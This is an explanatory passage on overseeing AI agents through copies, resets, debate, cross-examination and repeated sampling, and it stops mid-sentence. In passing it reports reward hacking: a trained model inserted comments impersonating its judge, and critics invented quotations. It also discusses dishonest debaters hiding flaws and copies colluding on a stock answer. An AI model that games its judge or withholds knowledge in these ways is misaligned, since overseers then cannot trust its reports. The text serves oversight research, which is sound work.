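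Suppose a boiler could have any of twenty faults. A heating engineer who guesses at random has only a one in twenty chance of matching a colleague, whether the colleague has found the right fault or is also guessing at random. So if two engineers agree, the owner has good reason to believe them, even though she knows nothing about boilers. But two copies of an AI agent that skip the diagnosis may well make the same guess, such as the most common fault in their training data. The owner could then infer very little from their agreement about whether either of them had examined the boiler.

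The cost of a second opinion also affects how experts behave. In the model by Xu and colleagues, returning to the same expert costs customers less than finding a new one. A dishonest expert can therefore sell a minor treatment for a serious problem, wait for it to fail, and sell the serious treatment when the customer comes back. Copying an AI agent makes a new opinion very easy to get, so the agent could not rely on customers returning for this reason. But Xu and colleagues also find that hiding a customer's history from dishonest experts can leave her worse off. Resets could cause a similar problem, because a reset agent has no record of which treatments have already failed unless someone supplies it.

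### A second opinion from a copy

The following calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Imagine an AI agent that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lemma is true. On 5 per cent of questions, every copy is wrong because of a misconception they all share. On the rest, each copy makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single copy is then wrong

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 per cent of the time.

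If the overseer asks five copies and goes with the majority, the answer is wrong when they share a misconception or when at least three of them slip independently. Three or more of five slip about 0.86 per cent of the time, which gives

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 5.8 per cent.

As with the false lemma, more copies cannot remove the shared part of the error, which is 5 per cent here. If the overseer instead asked five experts who each erred independently 14.5 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.4 per cent of the time.

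| Who answers | Majority of five is wrong | Wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with shared errors | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Independent experts | 2.4% | 0.014% |

Agreement between copies is also much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Five independent experts who agree are wrong about once in 7,000 cases, whereas five copies that agree are wrong 8.2 per cent of the time. The majority answer is more reliable when the copies disagree, because any disagreement rules out the shared misconception. In those cases the majority is wrong only 2.1 per cent of the time.

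This last result assumes that copies are equally likely to slip on every question. Some questions are so easy that no copy would slip, and agreement on those is a good sign. Real copies may also share a tendency to make a mistake without all making it every time, in which case disagreement would not rule out a common cause. How much of the error is shared has to be measured.

A different kind of expert gives the overseer more information than another copy does. Suppose five copies agree, and the overseer asks an outsider who is also wrong 14.5 per cent of the time but whose errors are independent of theirs. If the outsider agrees with the copies, the chance that they are wrong falls from 8.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the outsider disagrees, it rises to 34 per cent, which would justify a closer look. The outsider could be a human or a model with different training, though different models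 can also make the same mistakes.

### Paying experts to agree

In Azrieli's model, a principal can sometimes get honest work from experts without learning the right answer. The principal hires several experts, asks each for a report and pays them only if all the reports match. Requesters on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk can similarly give several workers the same task and pay a worker only if the answers match.

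In one of Azrieli's examples, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. An expert who does no work is right half the time. An expert who makes some effort, at a cost of 0.625, is right 75 per cent of the time. The principal hires two experts and pays each 10 if they agree and nothing if they don't.

If both make the effort, they agree 62.5 per cent of the time, because they are either both right (56.25 per cent) or both wrong (6.25 per cent). Each earns 6.25 on average, or 5.625 after the cost of the effort. If one guesses while the other works, they agree only half the time and the guesser earns 5. So each does better by working, as long as he expects the other to work. The principal also gains, because when the two agree they are right 90 per cent of the time.

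This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim if copies can take the experts' place. An AI agent has no use for the money, but an overseer could reward agreement when retraining the copies. The copies would then have a reason to do the work and report what they found, and requiring agreement would filter out some honest mistakes.

The scheme needs at least two experts who work, and their errors must be independent given the true answer. Two copies that always made the same mistakes would agree every time and collect full pay, even though they were right only 75 per cent of the time. An overseer might reduce this problem by giving the copies different evidence. For instance, one could read a proof while another searches for counterexamples by computer. Azrieli shows that reports on different aspects of a problem can still be checked against each other if the aspects are related,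 but the payments must grow as the connection weakens.

The experts must also not coordinate. If both always answer "yes" without doing any work, each earns 10, which is more than honest work pays. Azrieli proves that every contract of this kind allows an outcome in which nobody works. He partly solves this by adding a third possible answer, with payments that let one of the two experts earn slightly more by using it whenever the other gives a fixed answer. In his example, honest work then pays better than any outcome without effort.

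Azrieli argues that people who cannot talk to each other may struggle to settle on the same uninformative answer unless one stands out. An answer that stands out to one copy of an AI agent will probably stand out to all of them. Retraining could make this worse, since copies that drift towards a stock answer would score highly for it. Researchers have tried related schemes, known as peer prediction, on language models.

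The principal also has to pay more for honest work when she can't learn the truth. By Azrieli's formulas, each expert in the example would cost 3.75 on average if she could eventually see the right answer, compared with 6.25 when she can only compare reports. Hiring more experts is not always better, since two who are each right three quarters of the time are more informative than three who are each right two thirds of the time. This is a reason not to replace a few careful runs of an AI agent with many hasty ones.

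### An AI buyer that forgets

Resets can also help with Arrow's problem of how to let buyers inspect information before paying without giving it away. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, in which an AI buyer reads what is for sale and then forgets everything it does not buy.

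Rahaman and colleagues gave a buyer questions to answer, a budget, and access to sellers offering passages from 725 research papers on language models. This buyer could read the most promising passages in full before deciding. The researchers compared it with a buyer that saw only the titles of the paper and the section. In a test with 30 questions, each buyer chose among three passages, one of which definitely contained the answer. GPT-4 bought only the right passage about 17 per cent more often when it could read the passages than when it could not. The figure was 18 per cent for Llama 2 and 5 per cent for GPT-3.5.

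Reading before buying also led to better answers for the same money. The buyer in this test was Llama 2, and when it couldn't read before buying, its answers stopped improving once it had spent about $50 in the market's currency. GPT-4 judged the answers, and on a sample of 50 comparisons it agreed with two human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. The models date from 2023 and had some basic weaknesses. GPT-3.5, for example, often bought two passages containing the same information unless it first wrote out a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money.

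The bazaar is a second counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because the buyer's ability to forget gets it better information. The agent being reset is the principal's own, not the seller. As with the rival's drug formula, the buyer must really forget what it does not buy, and must recognise good information when it reads it. The experiment tested whether a passage answered the question, which is easier to judge than whether it was true. A well-written passage with a false claim could have sold just as well.

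A buyer can understand everything it reads and still lack something the seller knows. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a numerical example, which can be pictured as a firm estimating the chance that a supplier will go bankrupt. The firm starts with an estimate of 10 per cent. A seller knows that the supplier has missed a payment, which would raise the estimate to 40 per cent, and that the supplier's bank was partly to blame, which would then lower it to 20 per cent.

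If the seller is paid according to how valuable the information looks to the firm, the seller does best to mention only the missed payment. Under the example's scoring rule, the missed payment alone appears to be worth log 0.4 − log 0.1, while both facts together appear to be worth log 0.2 − log 0.1, exactly half as much. The seller gains by keeping quiet about the bank even though the firm reads everything the seller offers.

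Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to let the buyer also buy information about the information it is offered. Before it pays for the report of the missed payment, it can ask whether anyone has something to add, inspect those offers too, and forget whatever it does not buy. Somebody who knows about the bank can then earn money by offering that information. A copy of the seller could do this, since it would know about the bank as well, and its pay would depend on correcting the first report. But if the seller had never found out about the bank, its copy would not know about it either, and the firm would need another source.

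## Questioning copies against each other: proof systems and debate

A copy of a seller can correct the seller's half-truth because the copy knows what the seller knows. Cryptography has a stricter version of this idea, in which rewinding one party and asking it a second question is certain to reveal its secret.

### Rewinding a prover

In a proof of knowledge, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret without revealing it. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a simple scheme of this kind in 1989. The toy version below uses the secret 7 and works modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, and 17 becomes 6.

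The prover first publishes a number that determines the secret. It raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 13. (The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, which is where the 11 comes from.) With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from the published number.

To show that it knows the secret, the prover picks a random value, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The verifier replies with a challenge *c*, and the prover answers 3 + 7*c* modulo 11. If the challenge is 2, the answer is 17 modulo 11, which is 6. The verifier checks it by confirming that 2⁶ and 8 × 13² leave the same remainder, 18, when divided by 23. The answer does not reveal the secret, because the random value masks it.

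Now suppose the verifier can rewind the prover to the moment after it sent the 8, and send the challenge 5 instead. The answer is now 38, which becomes 5. Both answers contain the same random value, so it cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other:

(6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) = 7 (mod 11)

Dividing by −3 is the same as multiplying by 7 here, because −3 × 7 = −21, which is 1 more than −22, a multiple of 11. A prover without the secret could prepare for one of the 11 challenges, but if it could answer two, it could calculate the secret from those answers.

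Cryptographers use rewinding as a thought experiment, because a verifier normally has no way to rewind the prover, but the operator of an AI agent can actually do it. This makes Schnorr's scheme the clearest case in which replay extracts knowledge as well as behaviour, although applying it to AI oversight is an inference, not a result in cryptography.

The method works because the verifier can check the secret it extracts. If the prover had answered the second challenge with 4, the formula would have given 3, and the verifier would have rejected it because 2³ is 8 and the published number is 13. Most expert knowledge has no published number to check it against. An agent that knows of a specific attack on the encryption firm's protocol is close to Schnorr's prover, because the firm can try out the attack. If the agent has only a suspicion about page 60, the firm can extract it and still not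 know whether it is right.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

A verifier can also learn more by questioning two provers separately, as police do with two suspects. Suppose the provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It asks the other prover for the colour of one of those two countries, chosen at random.

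If no valid colouring exists, the second prover's answers must give the same colour to two neighbours. When the verifier picks their border, the first prover has to name two different colours, and at least one of them will contradict the second prover. On a map with 50 borders, the verifier catches the provers at least once in 100 rounds on average, so their chance of getting through 500 rounds uncaught is below 1 per cent. A single prover facing one question at a time could avoid being caught by naming any two different colours.

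In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved a far more general result, written MIP = NEXP. A verifier with limited time can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two or more provers who can't communicate. NEXP includes claims whose proofs are exponentially long, far too long for the verifier to read. With one prover, the verifier can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly over an enormous time. The map method would need too many rounds on a gigantic map, so the general proof first rewrites the claim in a form where any error shows up in many places.

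Copies of an AI agent suit this method because an operator can run them on separate machines and wipe their memories between questions. Their identical weights are not a problem, because the theorem already lets the provers agree on a strategy beforehand. A majority vote fails when the copies share an error, but with this method a false claim still forces a contradiction, however well the provers have prepared.

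Ordinary expert work doesn't have that property. Two copies that both believe a false lemma can keep describing it in the same way without contradicting each other. The guarantee applies to claims stated in a precise mathematical form. When the claim is about a disease or a market, questioning the copies can't replace observation.

### Debate and cross-examination

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a looser kind of questioning that a person could judge. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against each other. In a mathematical version of the game, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, because the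 debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough to check.

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI then tried debate with people as both debaters and judges, as they describe in *Writeup* (2020). One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. Informal debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

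Dishonest debaters often used ambiguous terms without being caught. One question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the total displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not. Because "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air, the dishonest debater could use whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged.

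The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it cannot choose the meaning that avoids the attack. If it answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step about water spilling over. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

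Cross-examination uses copying and resetting directly against withheld knowledge, and it is hard to do with people. Barnes and colleagues had to approximate it, for instance by having debaters promise to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer changed. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class that separate provers can reach. The team reported that it seemed to help in practice but gave no success rates. They also worried that it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, which is awkward when the opponent is also a copy.

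### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a flaw if one exists. Real debaters can't always do this. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called these obfuscated arguments, and cross-examination had not solved the problem.

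Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false but can't say which, because that would require knowing something about where the factors are. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater splits that range in two again. Each time the judge examines one of these smaller claims closely, it is almost certainly true.

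The honest debater could reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that one answer was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the error in the argument for it.

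Honest arguments can also be very long, which makes it harder to dismiss long arguments as suspicious. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but impossibly long in a form that a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments, each of which already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step. Even then, a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only 55 per cent sure of the whole argument.

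Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out and checked in full. (In complexity theory terms, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from NEXP to the much smaller MA.) Debate can still save the human judge a lot of reading.

For the encryption firm, debate is most useful in case B, where the agent doubts the lemma and says nothing. A copy rewarded for winning the argument has the same doubt and a good reason to point to page 60. In case C both copies believe the lemma, so neither attacks it. Obfuscation creates an intermediate case, in which the copies might be confident that the protocol is insecure, because they have seen many similar designs fail, but not know which of the 100 pages contains the mistake.

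Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything that a model knows, and said they were concerned with harm from misalignment rather than from incompetence. Debate in this form is a method for drawing out knowledge that a model withholds, and was never really meant to address Case C.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical reply, removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim a human can judge.

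In each round, the prover earns points if the estimator's figures for the parts don't fit the figure for the whole and the prover correctly named the direction of the error. The available points grow from round to round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses at the end, when human judgement replaces the estimator's figures.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover earns almost nothing because it cannot find a flaw in the estimates, whereas under the old rules it would have won because its opponent could not find the false subclaim.

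Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold off any dishonest prover in this way, on average over many questions, using not much more computing power than the prover. But the computing power needed rises steeply with *q*, the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover needs more favourable conditions to win. First, the AI system must be able to answer every subquestion in its argument correctly. Second, the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would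 have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4.

A mathematical proof is much less stable, because it usually depends on every lemma. If a theorem rests on ten lemmas and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the theorem may have a 10 per cent chance of failing, so *ρ* is 10. The protocol saves a lot of work only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The encryption firm's proof is therefore a poor candidate, while a review of the evidence on a drug is a good one. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct, which is safer than accepting a false one but means that the firm would lose a sound proof.

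An earlier version of the theory had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The result still assumes that training leads the debaters to near-optimal play and that the human's final judgements are right. In later theoretical work, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that a judge who makes systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. AISI separately objects that debate cannot combine correlated evidence.

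### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack skill

In many early experiments, debaters argued over a reading comprehension question about a passage that they could see but the judge could not. Two 2024 studies became the main reference points. Akbir Khan and colleagues used hidden passages in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found that debate helped. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. The judge could see the whole problem in these tasks, and they found weaker effects or none.

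Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage also shrinks in the reading tasks once the judge can see the passage. Some of the early success therefore came from debaters quoting text that the judge couldn't see. That judge could understand the passage if shown it, and so is in a much better position than the encryption firm, which can't follow the proof even with all of it in hand.

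Elasky and colleagues tested judges that lacked skill. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a second instance of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

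| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

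Of the five results, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In these cases a copy helped a judge who can't do the work, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

The gains appeared only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far less after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and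 further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A good critic can give the judge something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. The judge can try that input without being able to write the program, much as the encryption firm can try out an attack. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea without a contest by having models reduce a complex disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can verify. It is unclear how well either method would work on a five-year research plan, which has few points that a judge can check.

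### Training with a critic

Debate might matter more during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the official answers to measure accuracy and never showed them to the judge.

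In the ordinary version, the model only wrote solutions. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

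In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the share of the votes the solver did not get. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed there. Training on the official answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without official answers would not know when to stop training.

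The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without this limit, it wrote long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for long answers, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When they made the judge much weaker, by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

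One side experiment bears on whether a copy's knowledge can reach the overseer. The researchers trained the critic with the official answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. But it made slow progress when its task was to convince the weak judge of the truth, because the judge was hard to persuade even though the model had the knowledge.

This judge was also much more capable than the encryption firm. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues report a less encouraging result from a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026). The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the easier problems before training, and they think this led the researchers to weaken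 it by limiting how long it could reason.

### Human judges

The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge chose one of the statements before reading the arguments and again afterwards.

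| What the human judges read or did | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

So debate corrected mistaken beliefs, while a single advocate did not. The improvement is large, but a firm that accepted its judges' verdicts would still be wrong in more than a third of cases even with the best method, compared with half if it guessed. Judges who felt very sure after the debate were right about 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident.

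Language models did worse as judges on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This matters because most plans to use debate in training depend on AI judges, as people are too slow and expensive.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of language models discuss the debate before deciding, after instructing some models to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lowered accuracy, from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, though this could be chance. On seven-member panels of different models, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Among the copies, members who held the right answer but were in the minority gave it up 16.5 per cent of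 the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6 per cent of the time. The corresponding rates on mixed panels were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Using copies as judges therefore seems to make it easier for a wrong majority to prevail.

Human judges have weaknesses that a skilled debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments designed to trigger common biases. Only two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the debater using these arguments, compared with 119 of the 188 who decided on other grounds. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, but the difference fits the reasoning behind cross-examination, which is meant to show judges inconsistencies. No one could question a saved copy in the debates run by Elasky, Kenton and Carro and their colleagues, so the evidence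 for that use of replay is still mostly theoretical.

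## Experiments that run a model many times and compare the answers

In debate, copies of a model argue against each other. A simpler method is to ask a model the same question many times, resetting it each time, and compare the answers. An overseer can measure how much the answers agree, or pick one to use. Comparing answers takes less knowledge than judging them, so even the encryption firm could do it.

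As with the false lemma, the answers may all agree and still be wrong. Researchers mostly test these methods on questions with known answers, so they can count how often this happens.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such errors confabulations. They are arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, and a high value suggests a confabulation.

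To calculate it, the researchers first sampled ten answers to a question. A language model then sorted the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, *H* is about 0.90.

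Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school arithmetic. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70, even with some solved examples to guide it, and a classifier trained on questions with known answers scored 0.69.

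The method also works on longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three separate times. Comparing the answers caught false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. An overseer could check a long report in the same way, one claim at a time.

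Answers can also disagree when the model is right. In one case, a model gave the right year for the launch of a television service but only sometimes included the exact day, so the sorting step treated its answers as different.

Farquhar and colleagues also list errors that their method does not address. Some are unrecognised errors, where a model is wrong every time because its training data contained a common misconception or because it reasons badly in a systematic way. A model may also mislead people because doing so earned rewards in training, which can be a case of withheld knowledge. The researchers believed that confabulations were then a principal category of errors, but the open models they used dated from 2023.

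### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeated sampling does not reveal. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted the answer as a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

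Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repetition could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024 and the questions had short factual answers, so the trend may not hold for newer systems or for long pieces of work.

The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

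| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal computations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, at detecting errors that a model repeats across runs. A wrong answer that never varies has an entropy of zero, so it can look more trustworthy than a right answer that does vary.

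A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal computations whether an answer is right. It did better than guessing even on errors that the model repeated in every sample, so the computations sometimes contain evidence of such errors. But training a probe requires questions with known answers. The scores in the table come from probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to an overseer's situation than testing on similar questions.

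The best results came from having a second model read the first model's answer and probing both models. In the one comparison the researchers ran, a large second model from a different developer helped most, though even a much smaller one helped. This is probably because different models make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the overseer learned more from an outsider with independent errors than from another copy.

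The 9.6 per cent figure comes from a single pair of models, so it is not a general rate of shared error. The second model was five times larger than the first and may have known more. The figure also leaves out questions on which the second model gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

### Contradictions between related answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the overseer can ask a related question and look for a contradiction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes this for questions that have a right answer nobody can check, such as a forecast or a superhuman program's assessment of a chess position. The overseer only has to know how the answer to one question limits the answer to the other.

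Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such checks to forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One check is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. Another is that a candidate's chance of winning a nomination, multiplied by her chance of winning the election if nominated, must equal her chance of winning both. The researchers asked each question separately so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

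They measured contradictions by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event a chance of *a* and its opposite a chance of *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent give about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half the pairs.

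Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using questions that had since been settled. Violations of the nomination-style check correlated with forecasting error, at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The check on opposites was a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Some of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so making a model consistent wouldn't necessarily make it accurate.

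The researchers tested this by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question would pass several of the checks.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a model gives a merger a 30 per cent chance of happening and a 90 per cent chance of not happening. An overseer who takes ten points off each gets 20 and 80, which add up to 100. But if 30 per cent was right, the correction has made an accurate forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns of this problem and suggests using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to decide which to change, but this still requires someone who can judge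 the reasoning.

Newer models may also contradict themselves less often in simple cases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency checks. One tested whether a model avoided rating bitcoin as more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Both checks compared possible outcomes of a single event, where it is easier to be consistent than across separate forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which briefly surveys the field, cites other studies that found systematic contradictions, including in models that reason at length before answering. If models do become more consistent, these checks will flag fewer problems, and they won't detect false beliefs that are consistent with each other.

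### Choosing among a hundred answers

Repetition can also produce a right answer that a single run would have missed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model attempt software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts. An overseer benefits only if something can pick out the attempt that worked, as automatic tests can for software and a proof checker can for formal proofs.

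Tests can pass work that is wrong, though. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain why more attempts cannot fix this. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20 per cent of the time, and the tests let through 10 per cent of its incorrect programs. (These figures are illustrative.) If the overseer keeps sampling until a program passes, the chance that it is correct is

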